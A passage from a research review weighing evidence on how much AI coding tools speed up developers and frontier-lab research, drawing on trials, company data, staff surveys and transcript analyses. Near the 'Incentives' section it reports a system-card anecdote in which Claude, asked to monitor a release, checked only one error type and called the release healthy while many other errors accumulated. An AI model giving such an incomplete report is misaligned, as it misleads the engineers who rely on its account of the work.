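Cui and colleagues had detailed data on code quality only from Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, from a baseline of 60%. They found no clear change in the number of comments, conflicts with other people's changes, or the time until a pull request was merged. But reviewers can miss problems that appear later. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for such problems with 151 participants. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group was not significantly faster or slower on the AI-assisted code. The experiment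 took place in late 2024, before most developers used coding agents.

### Two earlier trials on set tasks

Two older trials gave everyone the same task, which removes differences in what people choose to work on. In one, run in May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues found a 55.8% time saving on a web-server task that was unusually well suited to a speed test. Twelve automated checks defined when the task was finished, and participants earned between $20 and $160 depending on their speed. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the comparison of times leaves out the 25 participants who did not, so the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

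Participants with Copilot in this trial estimated that it raised their productivity by 35% on average, well below the measured gain. Developers in the slowdown trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but this result shows that developers do not always do so.

Google's trial used a task closer to company work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers wrote a service that logs messages from a fictional product. They started from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and used Google's own infrastructure. Those with AI could use autocomplete and tools that adapted pasted code to its surroundings and edited code from a written request. They took about 21% less time than those without AI, a speedup factor of 1.27.

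Paradis and colleagues warn that the confidence interval is wide and that the result may not apply to other tools or later years. Borg and colleagues add that the effect was not statistically significant after controlling for developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. Google owns a frontier lab, but the engineers in the study came from across the company and were not chosen for doing AI research.

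### Company evidence on coding agents

AI coding tools have changed so much since these trials that newer company experiments would be more useful. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a large randomized trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, with 6,806 employees of an IT services company based in India. They randomly assigned employees to work without AI, with Copilot running only the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models, or with Copilot running stronger Claude models as well. Participants had one day to work on 14 programming tasks, and their code was graded with hidden tests. The registration, from August 2026, gives the design but no results.

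Half of each participant's tasks came as precise specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a nontechnical colleague, from which the participant had to work out what to build. Bennett and colleagues expect AI to help less with the interview tasks. This difference would matter to labs, where research ideas are seldom fully specified at the start. The trial is less suited to measuring total time savings, because its designers removed the tasks that the best model could solve alone on its first attempt.

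The most informative results so far come from a study at Microsoft, but it was not randomized. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied the company's introduction of two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They predicted how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the agents, based on the output of engineers who never used either one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain did not clearly decline over four months.

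As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the method itself produced the gain, but it doesn't rule out that adopters happened to start projects in January that needed more pull requests. All the engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% figure is an estimate of what the new agents added, not of the total effect of AI. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

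A University of Chicago study also found gains. According to LeadDev, a trade publication, companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than companies that did not. Because the companies chose their own defaults, the two groups may differ in many other ways, so this figure deserves less weight than one from a randomized trial.

### Why labs might gain at least this much

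The field experiments are a reason to expect at least moderate gains at labs. Participants were professionals doing their normal work, with the usual tests, reviews and deadlines, and they could use Copilot only when it helped. The companies counted completed work instead of asking for impressions, so the perception gap cannot explain the result. Lab staff also have far better tools than the autocomplete of 2022, and more practice using them. Cui and colleagues consider the number of developers and the fact that they were doing ordinary work strong support for applying the estimate more widely.

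If the later gain at Microsoft multiplied the earlier one, the combined factor would be $1.26 \times 1.24 = 1.56$. This is only a rough indication, because the two figures cover different engineers and one does not come from a randomized trial. A 56% gain would be large for a company, but well short of the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's research staff reported.

The company experiments used older tools, which weakens this argument. An agent takes over more of a task than autocomplete does, but leaves the developer with more to check. Better tools should eventually help more, but the gains may not rise steadily. Developers in the slowdown trial had much newer tools than developers in the company experiments, and still took longer with AI than without it.

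Another objection is that more pull requests do not mean equally more research. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched people who adopted AI tools with similar people from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The study is not randomized, but selection alone can't easily explain why the gain is so much smaller for releases than for code, since the same people produced all three.

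Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. People still review code and decide what to release, and extra code is of limited use if they cannot keep up. The study expresses this with an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, and estimates it at 0.25, which is low. Suppose that code $C$ and human effort $H$ both start at 1 and matter equally. Output is then

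$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

With eight times as much code and the same human effort, output rises to only 1.26 times its original level, and more code would add little. Kwa's calculation for research, which assumes that code can replace other work more easily, gives 2.83 times for the same increase. Nobody knows which assumption fits a lab better. The estimate of 0.25 comes from public software projects, and people can also move some of the time they save on coding into review. But with the two results this far apart, a count of code or pull requests is a poor guide to research output until someone measures the steps that follow.

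The estimates of 18%, 27% and 54% have such large errors that they could easily differ this much by chance even if the true effect were the same at every company, so the variation between companies is a weaker objection than it seems. Even the result of the abandoned Accenture trial is not far enough from the others to show that the effect really differed. The data don't show that the effect was the same either, and there are plausible reasons for a difference. Accenture's developers work for many clients and may use less common programming languages, on which Copilot would have had less training.

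Another randomized trial of Copilot, *Dear Diary* (2024), ran for three weeks at a large software company. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list it among the experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests. A trial that short could easily miss a 25% gain, so it doesn't contradict the pooled result, but it adds to the doubt about how large the gain is. A lab's engineers seem more like Microsoft's, who maintain their own long-lived products, than like Accenture's. That makes a gain in their ordinary engineering work more likely, but its size is still uncertain.

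### Side by side with the slowdown

The 95% ranges for the company's and Becker and colleagues' results don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the studies differed in almost everything that could affect their findings.

| | Company experiments | 2025 slowdown trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,867 company developers, from new hires to managers | 16 open-source developers with an average of five years on their project |
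| Tasks | Whatever the job required | 246 tasks from mature projects, listed in advance |
| Tools | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–2023 | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 |
| What chance decided | Who got access, or when | Whether AI was allowed on each task |
| Outcome | Pull requests completed per week | Time to finish a task |
| Result | 26% more | 19% longer |

Both results could be true of the same developer. Suppose a developer spends ten hours a week on tasks in code they know thoroughly and ten hours on routine tasks in other code. AI makes the familiar tasks take 19% longer and halves the time for the routine ones. The week's work then takes 16.9 hours (11.9 plus 5) instead of 20, a speedup factor of 1.18. A trial that sampled only the familiar tasks would correctly measure a factor of 0.84.

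If the developer then spends the 3.1 spare hours on additional routine tasks at half an hour each, the weekly total rises from 15 tasks to about 21. The gain in pull requests would be roughly 40%, more than twice the gain on the original work. The company experiments allowed this substitution, while the slowdown trial mostly prevented it by fixing the tasks in advance.

The numbers in the example are invented, and we can't tell from the real studies how much of the difference comes from people, tasks, tools or the way of counting. Longer-serving staff gained less in the company experiments, which fits the idea that familiarity matters. Lab work includes both kinds of task. An engineer adding a standard feature to an internal tool is in much the same position as the company developers, while someone modifying training code they have worked on for years is closer to the open-source maintainers.

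## What lab insiders can see, and how well they judge their own speedup

Nobody in the company experiments or the slowdown trial did frontier-lab work with the models that lab staff use now. Insiders do that work every day, so their accounts could be better evidence than any published trial, if they can tell how much of their speed is due to AI.

### The case for listening to insiders

Insiders use models before anyone else does. Anthropic's research staff already had Mythos Preview when the company polled them in March 2026. The company announced the model in April and gave only selected partners access, so an outside group could not have run a trial on it. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research doubts the poll's result, but notes that it was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much the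 model was speeding up AI research. Greenblatt considers the views of employees, managers and company leaders one of the best measures available for unreleased models.

Insiders also have more practice and probably fewer limits on computing power. The slowdown trial did not test running several agents at once, which is expensive but easier for a frontier lab to afford than for an open-source volunteer.

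Finally, insiders see whole projects. A trial built from two-hour tasks will not capture a week lost to a bug that an AI introduced a month earlier, or an experiment that nobody would have attempted without AI. A researcher who follows an idea from proposal to trained model, or to the decision to drop it, sees both.

But even insiders don't see the same project done without AI, so their access improves only one side of the comparison.

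### What Anthropic's staff have reported

In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. Anthropic also asked them what share of their work had involved AI a year earlier, with answers in bands of 20 percentage points.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more careful exercise in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on capabilities and safety issued with the model. Eighteen technical staff, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding agent Claude Code, spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research and engineering tasks. They took notes, kept transcripts and then estimated their productivity gain. The median estimate was 100%, or twice the productivity, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times. The gap between the two implies that a few people gave very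 high estimates.

Sixteen staff answered a similar survey about the next model, Opus 4.6. Their answers, quoted in a comment on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, ranged from 30% to 700%. The mean was 152%, and 44 points of that came from the one person who answered 700%.

| Survey | Respondents | Self-reported productivity, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
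| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | median 2, mean 3.2 |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 | median 2, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 on research teams | median about 4 |

The estimates rise over time, which is consistent with the tools improving. But each survey asked different people, and the median did not change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. There is also a selection effect, because the heavy users, who know the tools best, are the most likely to have found them useful.

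Insiders' figures also depend on what they think they are estimating. On February 13, 2026, Dario Amodei estimated the total speedup at 15% to 20%, while staff at about that time were reporting a median of 2x. Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings of "4x". One is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Another, which Greenblatt calls serial labor acceleration, is that everyone would have to work four times as fast, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do as well without AI. A researcher who spent last week on tasks that only AI makes practical could truthfully report 4x in the first sense and 1.5x in the second.

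Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the speedup in the second meaning is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would give answers closer to 1.5 than to 4. A true factor of 4 would cut Greenblatt's expected wait for AI that can fully automate coding from about four years to 1.3.

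Another commenter on the forum version suggests that people who have just received a better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days and now take minutes, and have not yet noticed which tasks hold them up instead. Anthropic's March poll came when Mythos Preview was new, so this could have raised the answers.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

The most detailed attempt to get better self-reports is METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026). Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years but used coding agents for only seven months.

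METR asked people to estimate AI's effect on the value of their work as well as on their speed. For value, it asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times for value and 3 times for speed.

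METR expected speed to be higher because of task substitution. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$ weeks without it. The academic can honestly report a speedup of almost 4, but the website may add very little to the research.

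METR had several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not. METR also looked into the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

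METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the perception gap, and METR leans weakly toward this explanation. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their jobs. If knowing about the gap did lower their estimates, people's estimates depend partly on what they have read about other people's errors.

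Looking back, the median survey respondent put the gain from AI in March 2025 at 1.3 times. Developers in the slowdown trial, which was under way that month, believed they had seen a similar gain when AI had slowed them down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed, so the similarity doesn't prove that its respondents were wrong about 2025. But the trial shows that a group of technical workers can remember a gain of about this size when none occurred.

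Another problem is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. Still, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that they value them. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the benefit.

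A survey at the bank BNY Mellon suggests that people can distinguish liking a tool from saving time with it, though those who doubt self-reports often assume otherwise. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 2,989 developers with access to Copilot. Some 86% of those who rated the tool were satisfied with it, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and reported time savings correlated at only 0.34. Nobody checked the reported hours against measured ones, so they may still be wrong.

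### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Coding agents save a transcript of each session, which makes it possible to estimate time savings without relying on memory. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff had generated in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated

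$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{time the person spent with AI}}.$$

Deng estimated the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was directing several agents.

Deng used two language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The first summarized the agent's actions but kept the code changes. The second estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful output. Deng instructed it to ignore failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and repairs to mistakes the agent had introduced.

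The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The highest estimate was for someone who ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, often kept more than ten terminal windows open, and wrote detailed plans that let some agents work alone for one to three hours. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents and had factors between 2.1 and 6.3. Running more agents may increase the savings, but people may also run more agents when their work is easy to hand over.

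Deng tested the second model against 34 estimates by staff. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs, which is close enough to tell a tenfold saving from none but not a 1.5-fold saving from a threefold one. Its estimates also tended to be too high. It could count a task as successful because the user had left without complaining, and miss that a later session had undone the work. The staff were likely to be faster at their own specialties than a typical experienced engineer.

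Even a perfect estimate of time saved would overstate how much more useful work people did. When one staff member reviewed eight pull requests, work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes with a factor of 4 for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has done $4 \times 4 + 4 = 20$ hours of work in eight, a factor of 2.5. METR therefore treats the results as upper bounds, but soft ones, because people may also save time with AI in ways that Claude Code does not record.

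Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its estimate of the effort behind work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

Deng also asked several METR staff, at the end of the day or the next morning, how much faster Claude Code had made their work. All of their answers were below the estimates from their transcripts, and most were below the 90% confidence intervals. The transcript estimates were probably too high, so this gap does not show that staff underestimated their speedup. But estimates based on detailed records can overstate the gain even more than workers' own estimates do.

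### METR's criticism of a staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to support this conclusion, so the report relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey.

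The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

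METR also criticized the wording. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a level requiring stricter safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer than "Unlikely", and Anthropic followed up only with them. One of the five never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic's original report counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of these follow-ups. It had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but thought people might feel more pressure in conversation than on a form.

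METR's other objections, the small sample and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers, also apply to the same survey's productivity estimates. METR still agreed the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a key field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it or request any redactions.

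The faults in the wording would lead staff to understate what the model could do, whereas the usual worry is that lab staff overstate it. The Opus 4.5 survey also gave participants an incentive to estimate low. Anthropic had decided that it could rule out dangerous automation only if the median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3x and fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher. A high estimate would therefore have caused trouble for the company, which makes it harder to dismiss the reported median of 2x as salesmanship.

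### Correcting a self-report

The slowdown trial offers a simple way to adjust insiders' estimates. Developers in the trial believed tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers' estimates were off by a factor of $1.19/0.80 = 1.49$.

If an insider reports a speedup factor of 2 and overestimates by the same factor of 1.49, the corrected speedup is $2/1.49 = 1.34$. The insider is still about a third faster with AI, rather than twice as fast.

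The calculation assumes that errors are proportional, but they might instead be a fixed share of the time a task takes without AI. The developers' belief was off by 0.39 of that time. An insider who reports a speedup factor of 2 believes that tasks take 0.50 of that time, so the same error would mean they actually take 0.89 of it, a speedup factor of only 1.12. We cannot tell from one trial which assumption is right.

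The freelancers studied by Peng and colleagues underestimated their gain, so the correction is very different. They believed they had sped up by a factor of 1.35, but the measured factor was 2.26. Their self-reports would have to be raised by two-thirds ($2.26/1.35 = 1.67$).

| Assumed error | Reported 2 | Reported 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown trial, in proportion | 1.34 | 2.7 |
| Slowdown trial, as a share of original time | 1.12 | 1.56 |
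| Peng and colleagues, in proportion | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The two groups estimated similar speedups, 1.25 and 1.35, although AI had slowed one group down and more than doubled the other's speed. The people, tools and tasks all differed, so two trials can't establish a rule. But people may report a modest speedup largely regardless of AI's actual effect. If so, dividing their estimates by a constant will not recover the true speedup.

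The error may also depend on the tool. A developer using autocomplete is at the keyboard the whole time, while a person directing agents may start a job, attend a meeting and return to finished code. With agents, the speedup therefore depends much more on whether it is measured by the person's own effort, the time until the job is done or the total work completed that day, and it is less clear which of these a self-report describes.

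Practice with AI might help people judge their own speedup more accurately. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, attributes part of the misjudgment in the slowdown trial to inexperience with AI, and argues that this part does not apply to Anthropic's staff. That is plausible, since people who use agents every day have seen them fail many more times. But someone who has not written code by hand for a year may have more trouble than the trial's developers did estimating how long a task would take without AI. Kwa also thinks self-reported speedups should be adjusted downward somewhat, even for experienced users.

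### Incentives and what insiders can check

Lab staff have reasons to overestimate their speedup that BNY Mellon's developers do not. They work for companies that sell the tools, and many of them chose the job because they expect a great deal from AI. News of a large success also spreads through a company more easily than news of an afternoon lost to an agent's mistakes.

Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, staff made several specific claims that the model had delivered a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up on each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only the positive claims. Claims picked out for being impressive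 will usually turn out to be less impressive when checked, and nobody looked for contributions that staff had overlooked.

Some problems also appear only after someone has estimated the speedup. In the system card for the later model Mythos 5, Anthropic describes an engineer who asked Claude to monitor a new production release. Claude checked for only one type of error and reported that the release looked healthy, while tens of thousands of errors of another type accumulated. An engineer surveyed before the errors were discovered might have counted the monitoring as time saved.

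But only insiders could have corrected the early claims about Mythos Preview. They knew who had proposed each idea and what the model had been told to do, while outsiders would have had only the original claims. Insiders' testimony is therefore more useful when it concerns events that colleagues can check, such as which steps a person specified or which experiment would not otherwise have been run. It is weakest when they sum up months of work as a single speedup multiple. Surveys of insiders are decent evidence that AI helps them, and perhaps that it helps them more with each model, but poor evidence of whether the speedup is 1.5x or 4x.

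METR and Greenblatt both think better surveys could narrow this range. METR recommends larger samples and questions about value instead of speed. It also recommends surveying managers or staff who study productivity, because they may be less biased about the gains than the people doing the work. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand exactly what each meaning of uplift implies, even if they are not representative. These employees are less likely to answer the wrong question, but they have also thought a lot about how fast AI is advancing and may fit their answers to a view they already hold.

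## Does skill or knowledge of the code shrink the gain?

Lab staff can't reliably measure their own speedup, so it helps to ask which of the people in the trials they most resemble. "Experienced" is too vague a word for this comparison. It can refer to general programming skill, years spent in one codebase, familiarity with a particular kind of task, or practice with AI tools, and each of these affects the gain differently. A simple breakdown of the speedup factor shows how:

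$$\text{speedup factor} = \frac{T}{s + c}$$

Here $T$ is the time a task takes by hand, $s$ is the time a person spends instructing the tool and waiting for it, and $c$ is the time they spend checking and repairing its output.

Years of experience in one codebase reduce $T$, so AI has less time to save. Suppose a maintainer can fix a bug in 30 minutes by hand but needs 35 with AI, a factor of 0.86, while a newcomer needs 90 minutes by hand and 50 with AI, a factor of 1.8. AI helps only the newcomer, although the maintainer is faster either way. The maintainer must also either explain unwritten knowledge of the project to the model or correct the mistakes it makes without that knowledge. But someone who knows the code well notices bad changes sooner, which reduces $c$.

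Familiarity with a task also reduces $T$, because someone who has done similar work has less to look up. General skill has opposing effects on the gain, since a good programmer writes code faster by hand but also gives more precise instructions and spots errors better. Practice with AI should raise the gain by reducing $s$ and $c$ and by teaching people when not to use the tool. It can also inflate the measured gain if people become slower at coding without AI.

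### Familiarity with the task

Becker and colleagues tested this most directly. For roughly the second half of the tasks in their slowdown trial, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 than on the rest. Developers also rated how much documentation they would need, and the slowdown appeared greater on tasks where they expected to need less. The second result is less reliable because the paper's description of how the ratings were divided contradicts the scale developers used.

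To compare the groups, Becker and colleagues added a term to their regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta_1 \mathrm{AI}_i + \beta_2 X_i + \beta_3 (\mathrm{AI}_i \times X_i) + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ is 1 for a familiar task and 0 for an unfamiliar one. AI changes the time for unfamiliar tasks by $e^{\beta_1} - 1$ and for familiar tasks by $e^{\beta_1 + \beta_3} - 1$, so familiarity shrinks the gain if $\beta_3$ is above zero.

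The trial was too small to answer this well. Its overall confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 for AI's effect on a log scale. Comparing two equal halves of the data doubles the error to 0.16, and having ratings for only half the tasks raises it to about 0.22. By this rough calculation, if AI had no effect on unfamiliar tasks, it would have to make familiar ones take about 55% longer for the difference to be statistically significant. Becker and colleagues call their evidence moderate and warn against relying on any single subgroup, since they examined so many.

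The developers' accounts fit the ratings. One had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned to write an unfamiliar kind of test on the third request to Cursor. But a developer said an agent could not outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code. These accounts make the mechanism plausible, but the three hours is the kind of estimate that these developers got wrong on average.

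One developer's AI tool found a helper function in their own project that they hadn't known existed. So people can spend years in a codebase and still face unfamiliar tasks there. The trial provides much less evidence on how years of experience affect the gain, because it deliberately recruited people with long experience and included no newcomers for comparison.

METR's second trial allows a rough comparison, because its new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. If large, old codebases were the main obstacle, these developers should have gained more from AI than the ten who returned from the first trial. They took only 4% less time with AI, while the returning developers took 18% less. The difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance, and the returning developers may also have had more practice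 with AI. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that AI helps more on younger projects.

### Tenure and seniority

The claim that AI helps senior staff less comes largely from the Microsoft experiment, the only one of the three company experiments for which Cui and colleagues had hire dates and job levels. They divided the developers into two halves at the median, in three different ways, and estimated the gain from using Copilot in each half. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both halves really gained the same amount.

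| Microsoft developers compared | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter and longer tenure | 39% and 13% (p = 0.21) | 27% and 8% (p = 0.28) | 35% and 9% (p = 0.26) |
| Junior and senior level | 40% and 7% (p = 0.13) | 21% and 16% (p = 0.77) | 29% and 13% (p = 0.47) |
| Lower and higher output beforehand | 33% and 24% (p = 0.65) | 28% and 14% (p = 0.38) | 30% and 18% (p = 0.55) |

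In all nine comparisons, the estimated gain is larger for the less experienced or less productive half, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The comparisons use the same people and overlapping measures of output, so they aren't independent evidence. For tenure, the p-value implies a standard error of about 21 percentage points on the difference in pull requests. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from newer staff gaining 15 points less than longer-tenured staff to gaining 67 points more.

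The difference is clearer when developers who were offered Copilot are compared with those who were not. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised pull requests by 15% among shorter-tenure developers and lowered them by 5% among longer-tenure ones. It raised them by 13% among junior developers and lowered them by 8% among senior ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but Cui and colleagues caution that they combine the effect of using Copilot with differences in how many people used it. Lower take-up can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss, so either chance contributed to the negative estimates or some experienced developers really did finish less.

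Longer-tenure developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it. The analysis counts anyone who ever used the tool as a user from then on, so part of the smaller gain for longer-tenure developers may come from using it less. The cutoff for "longer tenure" at Microsoft was also fairly low, somewhere between two and four years, which is less than the average in the slowdown trial.

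Summaries tend to leave out these cautions. The abstract by Cui and colleagues lists greater gains for less experienced developers as a finding, without mentioning that the difference could be due to chance. Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, quotes Demirer, one of the paper's authors, as saying of more experienced developers, "we actually don't see much of an effect". The article also reports a gain of 8% to 13% for senior developers, but that is the range for developers with longer tenure across the three measures of output. The range for developers in senior jobs is 7% to 16%. These are different groups, since a person can hold a senior job after a month at the company.

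The Google trial comes closer to isolating general skill, because the code was new to everyone. Paradis and colleagues predicted that senior engineers would gain more from AI. Their estimate was in that direction, but with a p-value of 0.706 it is no evidence of a difference. They still suggest that senior developers may work even faster with AI, a claim as weakly supported as the opposite one about Microsoft. They did find that senior engineers were faster in general, and each step up in level was associated with about 15% less time on the task.

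Engineers who coded at least five hours a day also seemed to gain more. The estimates imply that AI cut their time by about 35%, compared with 13% for those who coded less. But this difference is only as large as its standard error.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a much larger study without random assignment, found that the benefit went to senior developers. It used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in the public code of 160,097 developers and estimated that AI raised quarterly output by 3.6%. According to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), novices used the tools most but gained almost nothing. The sample is large enough to detect small differences, but developers chose when to use AI, so the senior developers who took it up may have been increasing their output for other reasons.

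This study and the Microsoft result could both be right. General experience may make people better at using AI, while knowing one company's code leaves AI less to add. None of these studies measured the two effects separately, so for now this explanation is a guess. The evidence doesn't justify assuming a small gain for lab researchers just because they are excellent programmers.

### Practice with AI tools

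In the slowdown trial, developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Earlier use of Copilot or chatbots made no visible difference either. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor, and only two developers had more practice than that, too few to show whether it helps. METR also sent some participants tips after watching their recordings, and judged them about as good with Cursor as its own researchers. A lack of basic skill is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown.

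The company data don't settle the question either. Cui and colleagues estimate a gain of 32% both in a developer's first three months with Copilot and after that, with standard errors of 18 and 22 points. In a comparison that doesn't rely on random assignment, the gain grows from 2% to 11%, but developers who stay with a tool may differ from those who have just started. In the Google trial, people who used AI for more of their work seemed to gain more from it, but again the difference could be chance (p = 0.235).

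None of this evidence covers people with as much practice as lab staff have. Someone who works with an agent for two hours each workday reaches 50 hours in five weeks. Working with agents may also take different skills. Autocomplete users mostly judge suggestions, while agent users have to define the job well and, if they run several agents, keep track of them all. METR (2026) analyzed staff transcripts and concluded that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate what AI can do for people who run several agents.

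### Differences within METR's late-2025 data

METR's second trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, so it should show whether the gain depends on the person and the task. The blogger TFD looked for such differences in the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). Tasks took 12% less time with AI when developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour (a speedup factor of 1.14), and 5% less time otherwise (a factor of 1.05).

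The direction matches the first trial, but TFD first tried the raw difference between the forecasts with and without AI, got odd results, and settled on the one-hour threshold after finding that high thresholds gave larger differences. It also reports no confidence intervals, so a seven-point gap chosen this way could be mostly noise. Requiring an expected saving of an hour also selects long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute job, so the split doesn't isolate tasks that are especially suitable for AI or unfamiliar to the developer.

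TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% saving, a factor of 1.33. The method pulls each developer's estimate toward the average to reduce noise, so it may understate real differences between them.

These figures help estimate how much the trial missed through selection effects. TFD assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best results in the data. The overall time saving then rises from 6% to about 20%, which is a 1.25x speedup. The calculation deliberately leans toward large savings, but it can't account for people unlike any of the participants. One participant avoided submitting tasks that they estimated would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If that estimate was even roughly right, some of the missing tasks had far larger gains than any group in the data.

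### Lab staff and the people in the trials

Lab staff don't match any one group of participants.

| | Slowdown trial | Microsoft experiment | Google trial | Lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | High, typically over ten years' experience | Entry level to manager | Professional, at least a year at Google | High |
| Time in the codebase | Five years on average | Median tenure of two to four years | None with the code supplied | Long for some systems, none for new experiments |
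| Familiarity with the task | Mixed | Not measured | Mixed | Mixed, often low in research |
| Practice with AI | Fewer than half had used Cursor | Mostly new to Copilot | Varied | Daily use of agents |

Engineers who maintain a lab's long-lived systems most resemble the developers whom AI slowed down, but the code changes so fast that time at the company is a poor measure of how well someone knows it. At the eightfold rate that Kwa takes from Anthropic's report, a contributor merges as much code in three months as they used to in two years. Much of the code must be recent, and Claude wrote most of it, so an engineer with five years at the company may be reading a given file for the first time.

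That figure doesn't separate new code for old systems from new code for experiments. The difference matters because code for a new experiment looks more like the work on which AI helped most. It has no long history to work around, and if the idea fails, the researcher can discard it without tidying it up. The researcher still has to check that it works as intended, since a hidden error could make a bad idea look good. For someone who knows the method well but has never written this particular program, AI could save a lot of typing and searching but leave most of the checking.

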